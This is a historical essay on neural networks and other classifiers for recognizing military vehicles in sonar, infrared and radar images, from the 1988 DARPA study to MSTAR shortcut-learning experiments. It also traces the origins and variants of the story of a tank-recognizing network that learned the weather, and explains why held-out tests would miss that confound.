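Philco's two-level design of 1968 had 837 interconnects. Searching one frame for one kind of target, at a million positions and in 60 orientations, would require about 50 billion multiplications. A 1988 simulator doing 10 million a second would need 84 minutes, far too long to keep up with an aircraft that took a photograph every 0.6 seconds. But Philco's engineers had also wanted a test on 300 empty frames, which would show whether the detector raised too many false alarms. If the photographs were available, the simulator could have finished this test for one kind of target in about two and a half weeks.

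The study's general conclusions emphasized hardware more than photographs. The participants warned that the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness" unless researchers got better machines. Yet every application they reviewed fitted comfortably on existing computers, and most ran on cheap personal ones. They argued that nobody could attempt larger problems, such as vision on the scale of an insect's, without faster machines. That is plausible, but it does not explain why there were so few useful small systems.

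The DARPA Neural Network Study describes 1960 to 1980 as a "wilderness" in which researchers carried on without money or support. Its timeline for those years lists mathematical models but omits Philco's detector and CONFLEX. But the armed services paid for trainable classifiers through much of the 1960s, often without calling them neural networks.

### What the applications panel found

The applications panel interviewed 55 researchers about 77 applications. Vision was the largest group, with about 30. Most of the systems, especially those for vision, existed only as simulations on artificial data. The study's overview lists four systems in regular use or being installed, but the applications panel counted only two: a word recognizer from Intel and Nestor's system for judging mortgage applications. None of these systems recognized military targets.

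Military interest was still strong. The program included talks by the army's Center for Night Vision on target classification, the Air Force Institute of Technology on laser-radar images, and General Dynamics on sensor targets. The panel also featured a network by Murali Menon of Lincoln Laboratory that learned to sort images without being given the right answers, but he had tested it on wire-frame drawings.

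### Tanks in infrared and laser-radar images

The test most directly relevant to tank recognition came from Hughes. M. Oyster, an engineer there, described the conventional method for recognizing a target in an infrared image, which was to classify it by its silhouette, much as Cornell had proposed in the early 1960s. If a tree hides part of a tank, the silhouette changes shape and the measurements are wrong.

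Hughes used what it called a parameter network. Some of its units represented local details such as edges and corners, and others represented complete objects. Each detail supported every object it was consistent with, and the objects competed until one won. Suppose 40 pieces of edge support "tank" and 18 support "truck". If a tree hides 15 of the tank's pieces, "tank" still has 25 and wins, whereas a measurement such as the silhouette's length might now be closer to a truck's. The network first searched for objects at low resolution and then refined the result, which reduced the number of connections it needed.

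In one test, Oyster covered parts of a tank in an infrared image with solid bars. The network recognized the tank and the conventional algorithm did not, and he wrote that the same difference appeared in a wide range of cases. In another test, he used a large database of unobscured targets with realistic levels of noise. The network had a "20% higher probability of recognition" than the conventional algorithm.

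This result is hard to judge from his account, which gives no number of images, no false-alarm rate and no description of the conventional algorithm beyond the general method. It is also unclear whether the 20 percent is a relative increase, such as from 60 percent to 72, or an increase in percentage points, such as from 60 to 80. The conventional method was bound to do badly on targets covered by bars, because the bars break up the silhouette it depends on. The result on uncovered targets is therefore more interesting, but it is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because a detector can recognize more targets simply by accepting weaker matches.

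The engineers had set the network's connections by hand. Oyster thought it "simply not practical" for a network to learn all the intermediate steps of target recognition, because the training would take too long. His network therefore could not have learned to recognize the weather from training images, though its designers could have adjusted it to suit the images they had. The network was closer to the optical system that Hawkins and Munsey built in 1963 than to a perceptron.

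The other work on tanks used laser radar, which measures the distance to each point of a scene. A network based on a model of human vision by Stephen Grossberg of Boston University filled in the outline of a tank partly hidden by two trees and noise. It had 400,000 units and 17 million interconnects, and ran slowly on a VAX computer. The network only completed the outline for another program to classify, so there is no recognition rate.

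### Sonar echoes, and comparison with other classifiers

The study's best-documented comparison of a trained network with a conventional classifier involved sonar. Paul Gorman of Allied Signal and Terrence Sejnowski of Johns Hopkins University used backpropagation to train a network to tell whether an echo came from a metal cylinder, which stood in for a mine, or a rock on the sea floor. They had 208 echoes. The network received 60 numbers describing how an echo's energy was spread across frequencies, and had one output for the cylinder and one for the rock. The researchers varied the number of "hidden" units in the layer between the inputs and outputs.

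They trained on half the echoes and tested on the other half, making sure both halves covered every angle from which they had recorded the objects. Training went through the samples 300 times. They repeated each experiment ten times from different starting weights and averaged the results.

| Hidden units | Training echoes correct | Test echoes correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 85.7% |
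| 3 | 98.1% | 87.6% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 89.3% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 90.4% |
| 24 | 100% | 89.2% |

Without hidden units, the network could not classify even its training echoes well. Adding only two raised its test score by more than 12 percentage points, but going from 12 to 24 brought no further improvement on new echoes.

For comparison, Gorman and Sejnowski built a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a new echo the label of the most similar known one. It got 82 percent right, about eight points below the network, a difference of about nine echoes in the test half. The comparison is not exact because they tested the nearest-neighbor classifier on all 208 echoes, not just that half. A trained human listener classified 84 percent of the network's test echoes correctly.

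The researchers also examined what the network had learned, which few of the earlier experimenters with tanks had done. They worked out which signals made each unit respond most strongly in a network with three hidden units, and found that the network used how quickly an echo began, how quickly it died away, and how wide a range of frequencies it covered. Human listeners relied on similar cues, which is good evidence that the network had not picked up some accident of the recording.

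However, all the echoes came from one cylinder and one rock, so the held-out test could show only that the network recognized those two objects. If that rock's echoes happened to begin slowly, the network would have learned this as a property of rocks. Testing whether it could recognize rocks in general would have required echoes from more rocks.

Other comparisons were less favorable to networks. Richard Lippmann of Lincoln Laboratory trained a network to recognize ten vowels, using half of about 330 samples from 67 speakers, and tested it on the rest. After 50,000 training steps, it had the same error rate as the best conventional classifier. The applications panel noted that speed and parallel processing, two of the advantages researchers claimed most often, were not exclusive to neural networks. It was more impressed by how easily a designer could apply a network without assuming anything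 about how the data were distributed, which had also attracted Highleyman to weighted sums in 1962.

The study's overview was cautious about whether training a network with examples would save work, although training seemed to spare the designer from analyzing data and writing a program for each new object. The participants did not know how training time would grow on large problems, and thought that designing the network might take as much effort as designing a conventional algorithm.

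### "Toy" problems and real data

The applications panel warned that it was easy to invent a "toy" problem on which a network would do very well, and that real data often had "subtle quirks" that made performance worse and harder to evaluate. The panel told researchers to avoid biasing their results through their choice of data, and to prefer data from real situations. It knew of no general method for finding hidden problems in an approach beforehand, apart from the experience of the researcher and the reviewers. The tank story, which appeared in print soon afterwards, is an example of such a problem.

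The panel's most detailed example was a network meant to recognize a shape anywhere in a picture of 100 by 100 points, with every point connected to every unit in the first layer. These connections don't indicate which points are next to each other, so the network would learn just as well if someone rearranged the points of every picture in the same way. There are 10,000 ways to shift a picture (if whatever leaves one edge comes back at the opposite one), but 10,000 factorial ways to rearrange its points, a number with more than 35,000 digits. The panel suggested that teaching the network to treat only the shifts as equivalent could take longer than the life of the universe.

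That exaggerates the difficulty, since training does not have to rule out the rearrangements one at a time. But it is true that a designer who already knows that a tank is the same object wherever it stands should not make the network learn this from scarce photographs. The panel recommended building this knowledge into the network, as the Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima had done in his neocognitron by using the same weights at every position. Philco's moving window had done the same in 1964.

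The panel also wanted benchmark problems and standard databases so that researchers could compare the accuracy, size and training requirements of their networks. Target recognition still had no agreed test, although the engineers who tested CONFLEX had asked for a common library of photographs in 1966 for much the same reasons.

### The recommendations and the money

The panel that compared neural networks with other technologies recommended a program of general research. It judged that networks were most likely to succeed in pattern classification, early vision, speech recognition, signal processing and robot control. It advised DARPA against building one large, highly visible system with rigid deadlines. This advice may reflect the agency's experience with its Strategic Computing program, which had tied research to ambitious military demonstrations. Robert Cooper, a former director of DARPA,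 had briefed the participants on that program.

The panel also wanted DARPA to set performance criteria, supply benchmark problems and databases, and review progress every year or two, including on projects that failed. This would have been a real change in target recognition, where companies chose photographs that made their systems look good and the army had classified Philco's results.

Late in 1988, The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reported that the study had suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years. *Military Funding*, a web page based on an essay by Tyler Folsom, gives the figure as $390 million over the same period. It also says that DARPA identified seven defense applications, all of them complex sonar, radar or infrared systems. This list is more military than the panel's, and infrared and radar were the sensors the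 armed services were using to look for vehicles. The page gets Lupo's first name wrong, so its other details may also be wrong, but the two totals are close enough to refer to the same proposal.

Lupo wrote in his foreword that neural networks would provide "the next major advance in computing technology", and *Military Funding* quotes him as saying, "The future of machine intelligence is not AI." By AI he meant programs that reason with rules and symbols, which DARPA had favored until then. Students were also enthusiastic, and *The Scientist* reported that courses at the Marine Biological Laboratory and Caltech had turned some away.

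Widrow was more guarded, although he had worked on such machines for nearly thirty years. He thought the research was serious but wrote that extravagant claims cast "a dark shadow" over it, and that the field still had to prove it could solve important problems better than other methods. The applications panel said that some of the literature could make a naive reader think neural networks were magic, but that their performance in simulations was "far from awesome". In February 1988, as the study was ending, Computerworld ran an article on the "glamour and glitches" of neural networks, according to the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Feb. 15, 1988*.

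DARPA's first step was much smaller than the proposal. About a year after the agency commissioned the study, The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* reported that it was about to announce a two-year program of "seed grants". Some of the later experiments on military vehicles came out of this program. It is unclear how much money DARPA granted. The long-term aim was to explore what advantages neural networks had over conventional computers, which was close to the question Feynman had asked.

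## Neural networks trained on military vehicles, 1989 to 1999

In the 1990s, two researchers at the Army Research Laboratory tested their own conventional classifier for military vehicles on the same infrared images that others had used to test a neural network. This was one of the decade's clearest comparisons between the two methods. Most experimenters now worked with infrared or radar, and few with aerial photographs.

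### Hopes for networks in 1990

In 1990, Michael Roth, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, reported in his survey *Neural Networks for Automatic Target Recognition* that high false-alarm rates were still a problem for target recognizers. He blamed them on how much targets and their surroundings vary with lighting and viewing angle. He hoped that learning from examples would save the enormous amount of time it took to write rules for every target and environment, though the DARPA study had expressed less confidence that it would.

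His evidence came mostly from simulations. In one, a network picked weak features out of heavy clutter and improved the signal-to-noise ratio by more than 12 decibels, a factor of about 16. He gave no recognition rate for vehicles, and he thought target recognition needed substantial development before anyone could use it in operations.

Engineers at the same laboratory did compare a network with conventional classifiers, but on ships. In *New Directions in Missile Guidance*, Boone, Constantikes and colleagues used radar profiles, which record the strength of the echo at each distance along a ship. Their network had two hidden layers and learned by backpropagation. Its inputs were 16 numbers from a Fourier transform of the profile, five measurements of the profile's shape (such as its length and number of peaks), or both. The shape measurements worked better than the Fourier numbers and were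 less affected by added noise, and the two sets together worked best. In the noise test, however, the two conventional classifiers received only the Fourier numbers, so the network's success with the shape measurements may be due more to the measurements than to the network.

*Selection of Optimal Textural Features for Maximum Likelihood Image Classification* (Rosenblum, Salvaggio and Schott, 1990) used aerial photographs, but its classifier was statistical, not a neural network. The researchers digitized four photographs, two of railroads and two containing camouflaged targets. They calculated measures of texture around each pixel, such as the standard deviation of brightness in a three-by-three square, and kept the most useful ones. The computer then assigned each pixel to the class whose samples it most resembled. It correctly classified about 96 percent of the pixels in samples kept out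 of training. But those samples apparently came from the same photographs as the training samples, so the result doesn't show how well the classifier would work on a new photograph. The classes in the railroad scene were types of ground cover, such as trees, grass and roads, not vehicles.

### A network for infrared images, layer by layer

Chan, Nasrabadi and Mirelli combined stored templates with neural networks in *Multi-Stage Target Recognition Using Modular Vector Quantizers and Multilayer Perceptrons* (1996). Chan and Nasrabadi explained the template stages in more detail in *Automatic Target Recognition Using Wavelet-Based Vector Quantization* (1997) and *Automatic target recognition using vector quantization and neural networks* (1999).

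The classifier starts with a small picture that another program has cut out around a possible vehicle. A tank is much narrower from the front than from the side, so the classifier tries a set of rectangular windows, each sized for one type of vehicle seen from one range of directions. Ten types and four views (front, rear and two sides) make 40 windows. Each window cuts off the ground that would lie to the left and right of such a vehicle.

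The next stage divides the area inside the window into blocks and compares each block with a codebook, a set of templates learned from training pictures of that vehicle in that view. This is the vector quantizer of the title. If a block has the brightness values *x*₁ to *x*ₖ and a template has *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, the error of the match is

*d* = (1/*k*) [(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + … + (*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)²].

Suppose a block has four points of brightness 50, 60, 20 and 10. A template with 48, 63, 18 and 11 gives an error of (4 + 9 + 4 + 1)/4 = 4.5. A template with 30, 30, 40 and 40 gives an error of 650. The codebook outputs only its smallest error, here 4.5.

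The errors then go to an array of multilayer perceptrons (networks with hidden layers), apparently one for each window. If a bush hides a tank's wheels, the blocks at the bottom of the window match badly, but a perceptron can learn to accept the tank when the other blocks match well. A final perceptron uses the results for all the windows to classify the vehicle by type.

Training sets the templates in two steps. In the first, K-means, the computer groups similar blocks and makes each template the average of its group. Templates for different vehicles can turn out very similar, because nothing in this step pushes them apart. The second step, learning vector quantization, corrects them. Suppose one point in a tank picture has a brightness of 50, while the same point is 42 in the best tank template and 56 in the best truck template. With a learning rate of 0.1, the tank template moves a tenth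 of the way toward the picture, to 42.8, and the truck template moves the same fraction away from it, to 56.6. The computer makes these corrections only when the picture matches the two templates almost equally well.

The complete classifier identified 90.3 percent of vehicles in a moderately cluttered test set and 65.3 percent in a highly cluttered one.

### The same vehicles in harder conditions

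By 1997, Chan and Nasrabadi had a much larger collection of images from an infrared sensor for the Comanche helicopter. The Army had recorded them at sites in California, Arizona and Michigan, in summer and winter, by day and night, with hot and cold vehicles. The vehicles included M1, M60 and T-72 tanks, armored personnel carriers and trucks. The sensor apparently viewed the vehicles nearly horizontally, since their height in the images did not depend on which way they faced.

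This time the classifier used templates without perceptrons. It split each picture into four bands, one holding averages of neighboring points and three holding the differences between them, then subtracted each band's mean and divided by its standard deviation. This normalization removed differences in overall brightness and contrast. Together with the clipped background, it left few weather-related cues for the classifier to use. The normalization could not remove the bright spot of a running engine, though.

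The researchers trained the classifier on 13,860 images of vehicles in the open and tested it on 3,456 images of vehicles in and around clutter, against different backgrounds and in various weather. They then mixed the two collections, trained on a random 80 percent and tested on the rest.

| Training images | Test images | Training images correct | Test images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the open | Vehicles in harder conditions | 99.72% | 75.12% |
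| 80 percent of both collections | The other 20 percent | 99.47% | 93.53% |

The drop from 99.72 to 75.12 percent is one of the decade's best measurements of how changed conditions affected accuracy. The test set contained only five of the ten vehicle types, but the classifier had to choose among all ten, so guessing would have scored about 10 percent. The 75.12 percent figure is slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best of 35 rounds of training by its score on the test images. They did not break the results down by site, season or time of day, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the weather and how much from the clutter.

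Chan and Nasrabadi thought that the classifier did better after mixing because it had learned some characteristics of the harder images. That is probably true, but the random division also made the test easier because the sensor had recorded each vehicle at every five degrees. The training set could include a truck seen from 40 degrees while the test set included the same truck, in the same place, seen from 45 degrees. The figure of 93.53 percent therefore measures accuracy at locations the classifier had already seen in training. At a new location, accuracy should be closer to 75 percent, and perhaps lower.

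*Automatic target recognition using a multilayer convolution neural network* (Mirelli and Rizvi, 1996) describes the neural network used in the comparison. The network first estimated the vehicle's general shape, then used 14 convolutional networks, each optimized for vehicles of a particular size and shape. Each had four layers with 25 to 50 small sets of weights, applied at every position in the picture. A final perceptron combined the outputs of the 14 networks.

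Mirelli and Rizvi's network identified 73.41 percent of the harder images, against 75.12 percent for the templates. The difference was about 59 pictures out of 3,456, many of them probably near-repeats, so the two methods were about equal. (Textbooks often count learning vector quantization as a neural network too, but Chan and Nasrabadi grouped it with the traditional methods.) Mirelli and Rizvi estimated that their network had too much capacity to memorize, and expected it to improve with less.

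Both experiments relied on another program to find the vehicles first. Chan and Nasrabadi assumed that this program would produce very few false alarms, and did not measure false alarms themselves. Mirelli and Rizvi tested whether their network could tell vehicles from objects that another recognizer had mistaken for them, and it was right 95.1 percent of the time. If it rejected 95 percent of false alarms, it would reduce the 500 on the imaginary strip of film in the first section to about 25.

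Modular networks remained popular at the laboratory. In *Automatic target recognition using a feature-decomposition and data-decomposition modular neural network* (1998), Wang, Der and Nasrabadi divided the work among expert networks and trained another network to combine their answers, which improved the results on a large set of infrared images. Comparisons with outside work were difficult. Chan and Nasrabadi noted that most published classifiers distinguished five or fewer vehicle types and used fewer than 100 samples, and that there was still no common set of infrared test images.

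### The Army's verdict in 1997

*Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) reviewed the Army laboratories' tests of over 75 target recognizers since the early 1980s. The earliest detected no more than 70 percent of targets even with little clutter, and identified the type of vehicle little better than chance. They did much worse on targets or in conditions outside their training set. By the 1990s, recognizers that compared the image with templates detected about 80 percent of targets in low to medium clutter, but their false-alarm rate was still high.

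The Army ran many of these tests on a 1:400 scale model of terrain at Fort Belvoir. Staff painted the model vehicles, rocks and trees to imitate their appearance in an infrared image, filmed them with a television camera and reversed black and white. Ratches and colleagues reported that recognizers performed the same on matching images from the model and from real infrared sensors. The model also let the Army show the same scene to machines built years apart, or to machines and people.

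| Average result in fairly low clutter | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 68.8% | 68.3% |
| False alarms per square degree of view | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Correct type out of three (chance 33%) | 70.5% | 66.3% |
| Correct type out of eight (chance 12.5%) | 28.9% | 58.6% |

The machines found as many targets as people did and were as good at distinguishing a tank from a personnel carrier or a truck. But in a field of view of two degrees by three, the average machine would raise about 49 false alarms, compared with one or two for the average person. The machines were also much less accurate than people when there were eight vehicle types to choose from. They identified an M60 tank correctly 17 percent of the time and misidentified it as an M163 antiaircraft vehicle 19 percent of the time, while people identified the M60 correctly 77 percent of the time.

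Ratches and colleagues concluded that some recognizers were good enough to help a soldier, provided there was not too much clutter or too many possible kinds of target. They called operation without a person "still an unattainable goal". They mainly blamed the lack of a theory that could predict how a recognizer would perform. Nobody could even measure clutter, because it depends on the target. In infrared images, an American desert is full of clutter for someone looking for men, because the cacti look like men, but has almost none for someone looking for vehicles.

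They mentioned neural networks only briefly, as one approach "now under evaluation" for combining information from several sources. They expected more from using several sensors together. In a desert test, adding radar or laser measurements to infrared had reduced false alarms by almost a factor of ten.

DARPA also lost its enthusiasm for neural networks. Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008) cited observers who said the agency had overfunded them in the previous decade and expected too many returns too quickly. A spokesperson said DARPA had no neural network projects under way by then.

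### MSTAR: ten vehicles in a field

Ratches and colleagues wanted a standard set of images that all researchers could use, because security classification had restricted access to so much of the data. DARPA and the Air Force were already producing one for radar, called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which dates from the mid-1990s. DARPA sponsored the measurements, and the Air Force's Wright Laboratory distributed data to researchers such as Barnes and Keel, who were developing a classifier with Navy funding.

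An aircraft recorded the vehicles with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) lists the ten types of vehicle in the public set: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, four armored personnel carriers, an artillery vehicle, an antiaircraft vehicle, a truck and a bulldozer. The radar kept its beam on one area as the aircraft passed and could resolve details of about one foot. It recorded each vehicle at almost every degree around a full circle.

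In the standard test, researchers train on images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal and test on images taken at 15 degrees. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used 3,671 images for training and 3,203 for testing. The test images are all new, but the test is not demanding because they differ mainly in having shadows about 14 percent longer. Modern networks classify about 99 percent of test images correctly.

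### Recognizing the vehicle without the vehicle

Researchers have suspected since 2004 that part of this score comes from recognizing the ground around the vehicles. According to Shaya's review, Schumacher and Rosenbach warned that year that several recognizers were scoring well because the training and test images shared the same background clutter. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the clutter alone, and it got over 40 percent right, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

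Shaya repeated the experiment with ConvNeXt, a modern network that its developers had already trained on ordinary photographs. Each image was 128 pixels square, with the vehicle in the middle. Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels to zero in both the training and test images, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. He also ran the reverse experiment, in which the network saw only the central 64 by 64 pixels. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

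| What the network saw | Images correct |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% |
| Ground only, central 64 × 64 points removed | 74.9% |
| Ground only, central 96 × 96 points removed | 73.3% |
| Central 64 × 64 points only | 98.5% |
| Guessing | 10% |

Another network, SARATR-X, was trained on about 180,000 radar images and reached 79.2 percent on the narrow frame of ground. It did no better than ConvNeXt on whole images, so the usual test would not have revealed the difference.

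Shadows can't explain most of the result, although the frame might contain part of the vehicle's shadow, which is a clue to its shape. In a 2018 study that Shaya cites, Heiligers and Huizing identified 77 percent of the vehicles from their shadows alone. A vehicle 2.5 meters high casts a radar shadow a little over nine meters long at 15 degrees. The points in MSTAR images are about 0.2 meters apart, so the smaller square reaches 6.4 meters from its center and the larger one 9.6 meters. Shadows would often extend past the smaller square, but only their tips would extend past the larger one. Yet accuracy was only 1.6 percentage points lower with the larger square.

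Networks trained on whole images evidently do use the ground, even though the vehicle alone would be enough for a score of about 98 percent. The experiments above could not establish this, because they only show what a network can learn when it has no other information. Belloni and colleagues, also in Shaya's review, trained a classifier on whole images and then removed the clutter from the test images. Its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent, almost as far as when they removed the vehicle instead (27 percent). Some of that fall may come from the blank areas, which the classifier had never seen in training. But when Geng and colleagues replaced the clutter in the test images with other clutter, which leaves no blanks, accuracy still fell to between 50 and 60 percent.

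### Why the ground identifies the vehicle

The most likely explanation is the vehicles' positions. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition* reports that the standard training and test sets contain the same vehicles in the same configurations, and *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) adds that the vehicles were at the same positions in the environment. The background was therefore the same in both sets.

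Suppose the T-72 stood beside a strip of rough grass that returned a strong echo, and the truck stood on smoother ground. The radar recorded both places from every side at 17 degrees and again at 15 degrees. A network that associated the rough strip with the T-72 in training would detect the strip again in the test. The places need not look different to a person, and in MSTAR they probably did not, since all the vehicles stood in grass.

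Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, found a second cause of the networks' dependence on clutter. The strength of the vehicle's echo relative to the ground's followed a similar pattern in the training and test sets. When they randomized the relative strengths to remove this similarity, networks depended less on the clutter, but large networks still learned its texture. Shaya points out that the details of the collection that might settle the question are not public, so the explanation remains an inference.

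The finding applies to ten vehicles under the standard test, with training at 17 degrees and testing at 15, but not equally, since Heiligers and Huizing found that their network relied on clutter for six of them. The 73 percent figure doesn't cover MSTAR's harder tests, which use larger changes of angle or different versions of a vehicle. It also doesn't show that the classifiers of the 1990s used the ground, although Schumacher's warning came before researchers were using modern deep networks.

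If a network recognizes the place and not the vehicle, the ground should no longer help it once the vehicles move somewhere else. MSTAR can't be used to test this, so Shaya used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicles in five scenes. When the training and test images came from the same scenes, a network given only the ground identified 63.3 percent of the vehicles, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. He then trained networks on two simple scenes and tested them on three cluttered ones. Networks given only the ground were right on 75.6 percent of held-out images from the training scenes but only 6.9 percent of images from the new scenes. In the new scenes, networks given whole images were right 22.8 percent of the time, and those given only a square around the vehicle were right 30.8 percent of the time.

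Even 30.8 percent is a poor score, which may be partly due to the size of the square. It was 80 points wide, while a typical vehicle fitted into a box of 45 by 45 points, so about two-thirds of the network's input was still ground.

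## The story of the network that learned the weather, compared with the record

A network that recognizes a T-72 by the grass around it has much the same fault as the network in the tank story. The MSTAR images are public, so anyone can repeat the experiment, but the people who tell the tank story provide no images and name no researchers or laboratory.

### The version of 1992

The earliest known version in print is in "What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do" (1992), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of artificial intelligence, and his brother Stuart, an engineer. In their account, the army wants a network to recognize tanks partly hidden behind trees. Researchers photograph a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks sticking out from behind the trees, and train a network to tell the two groups apart. It does well, even on pictures kept out of training. To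 make sure, the researchers take more pictures in the same wood, and on these the network fails completely. Eventually someone notices that the sky was cloudy when they photographed the empty wood and sunny when they photographed the tanks, so the network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from one without them.

The brothers were making a philosophical point. Any set of examples fits more than one rule, and people settle on the same rule because they share a sense of what matters. A network has no such sense, so they argued that one could equally well say it had followed a different rule all along. The story didn't have to be true for this purpose, and they introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications". (Connectionism is another name for research on neural networks.)

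Hubert Dreyfus told the story again that year, in nearly the same words, in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*. Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that Dreyfus left out "the legend of" and so presented the army's network as fact. Neither text cites a source. The book is a revision of a 1972 edition, which does not include the story, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen's collection of versions. Dreyfus may have heard the story only after 1972, or he may have known it and seen no reason to use it because perceptrons were already out of favor.

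### The retellings

The earliest version by date comes from Chris Brew, who said in October 2017 that he had heard the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network. An anonymous reader told Branwen of hearing about the tanks from a lecturer in 1990. Both accounts are memories written down long afterwards. The first trace with a firm date is a similar story in the fourth episode of the documentary series *The Machine That Changed the World*, broadcast on November 8, 1991. Branwen takes this as a sign that Dreyfus was already telling the story.

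Erich Harth included the story in *The Creative Loop* (1993), a book about the brain. In September 1994, Fernando Pereira told it on RISKS, an online forum about computer failures. In his version, a defense contractor's network had learned the average brightness of the pictures. He asked whether this had happened or was "urban folklore". The same year, Royston Goodacre and two colleagues told the story in a tutorial for chemists and gave the BBC television program *Horizon* as their source.

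Fraser (1998) supplied much of the detail that later became standard. In his version, set in the 1980s, researchers took 100 photographs of tanks hiding behind trees and 100 of trees alone. They locked half of each group in a vault and trained the network on the rest. The network then classified every photograph from the vault correctly. The Pentagon was pleased but suspicious, and ordered a new set of photographs, on which the results were "completely random". The researchers had photographed the tanks on a cloudy day and the trees alone on a sunny one, the reverse of the Dreyfus brothers' version. Fraser wrote that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter".

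In 2003, Null and Lobur's textbook *The Essentials of Computer Organization and Architecture* repeated the details of the 200 photographs, the half kept secret and the tanks photographed under cloudy skies. It ends with the government as the "proud owner" of a very expensive network that can tell whether it is sunny, much as Fraser's version ends with the military as the "proud owner" of a multimillion-dollar computer that can do the same. Null and Lobur almost certainly took the story from Fraser or from a source they shared with him, but they left out Fraser's doubts and presented it as something the US military had done. Hubert Dreyfus had left out a similar warning in 1992.

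The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the story to people concerned with the dangers of AI and repeated it in several essays on the subject. His 2008 version has the same 200 photographs, with the tanks photographed on cloudy days. He said he had seen the story cited as fact but had never tracked down an original source.

Marvin Minsky told the story differently in a video from January 2011. In his version, a perceptron at "one of our research institutions" learned to separate pictures of a forest with camouflaged tanks from pictures without them. A few hours later, the researchers found that the two rolls of film had been developed differently, and that this, rather than the weather, had made one set of pictures slightly darker.

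Other versions changed the machine's purpose or how the photographs were taken. In a 2002 lecture at Rice University, the machine was meant to help unmanned tanks tell friend from enemy in the 1991 Gulf War. In Gordon Rugg's 2007 statistics book, NATO researchers photographed their own tanks in Arizona and Warsaw Pact tanks on the steppes in winter, then failed in front of the officers they hoped would pay for more work. Blay Whitby called the story an urban myth in his 2012 introduction to AI. In his version, the photographer shot pictures of the tanks in the morning and of the empty range after lunch.

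| Version | Date and place | Photographs | False cue | How the fault came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Early days of the perceptron, a wood | No number | Shadows (tanks in sun) | New pictures of the same wood |
| Pereira, 1994 | No date, a US contractor | No number | Average brightness | New pictures from the client |
| Fraser, 1998 | 1980s, among trees | 200, half held back | Color of the sky (tanks under cloud) | New pictures ordered by the Pentagon |
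| Rice lecture, 2002 | Gulf War | No number | Blue skies and sharp pictures against hazy spy photographs | Tanks in a field trial shot at everything or nothing |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | No date, among trees | 200, half held back | Cloudy or sunny day (tanks under cloud) | The Pentagon's own tests |
| Minsky, 2011 | No date, a US research institution | Two rolls of film | Development of the film | The researchers noticed within hours |
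| Whitby, 2012 | No date, an army range | No number | Angle of the shadows | The network reported a tank that no one could see |

Branwen concluded that almost every detail of the story that could vary does vary, as in an urban legend. This is good evidence that the story spread by word of mouth, but not that it is false, because people garble true stories too. Branwen's example is the popular tale that the organizers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. They actually proposed that ten people work for two months, and they promised only a significant advance. People can trace even this badly distorted tale to a real document, but they can usually trace the tank story no further back than Dreyfus.

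The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm and failures involving AI, now lists the story as an incident called "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". One of the three reports filed there is *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, in which Branwen argues that the incident probably never happened. His list of versions ends with a New York Times article from October 2017, in which Tomaso Poggio of MIT says the army photographed American tanks in sunshine and Russian tanks under cloud. More recent evidence, such as Shaya's 2026 experiments with MSTAR, concerns the fault the story describes, not whether the story is true.

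### Why the held-back photographs did not help

In several versions the researchers keep half of their photographs for testing, as Highleyman recommended in 1962. Even a perfectly conducted held-out test would have missed this fault, though listeners sometimes conclude that the story can't be right or that the researchers must have botched the test.

Suppose, as in the 1992 version, that all 100 tank photographs were taken on a sunny day and all 100 empty ones on a cloudy day. The researchers train the network on half of each group, chosen at random, and test it on the rest. The test photographs have the same link between tanks and sunshine as the training photographs, so a network that has learned to label only bright pictures "tank" will classify all 100 of them correctly.

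The test rules out the possibility that the network had only memorized its training photographs. Such a network would have to guess at the others, and its chance of guessing 100 in a row correctly is about 1 in 10³⁰. The researchers could therefore be sure that the network had found some real difference between the two groups. They couldn't tell from the test which difference it was, because the 200 photographs were taken on only two days, one with tanks and sunshine and one with neither.

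A third set of photographs would expose the fault if the photographer had taken them so that the weather did not indicate whether a tank was present.

| Test photographs | With tanks | Without tanks | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back half | 50 in sun | 50 under cloud | 100 of 100 |
| New set, all on one sunny day | 50 in sun | 50 in sun | 50 of 100 |
| New set, both kinds in both weathers | 25 in sun, 25 under cloud | 25 in sun, 25 under cloud | 50 of 100 |
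| New set, weather reversed | 50 under cloud | 50 in sun | 0 of 100 |

The second and third sets give the same score, but the researchers would see a different pattern of answers in each. On pictures from a single sunny day, the network would answer "tank" every time, and this alone would suggest that it was responding to something all the pictures had in common. It would give Fraser's "completely random" answers only on a set taken in mixed weather. If the photographer had again taken the tanks in sunshine and the empty scenes under cloud, the network would have passed a third time.

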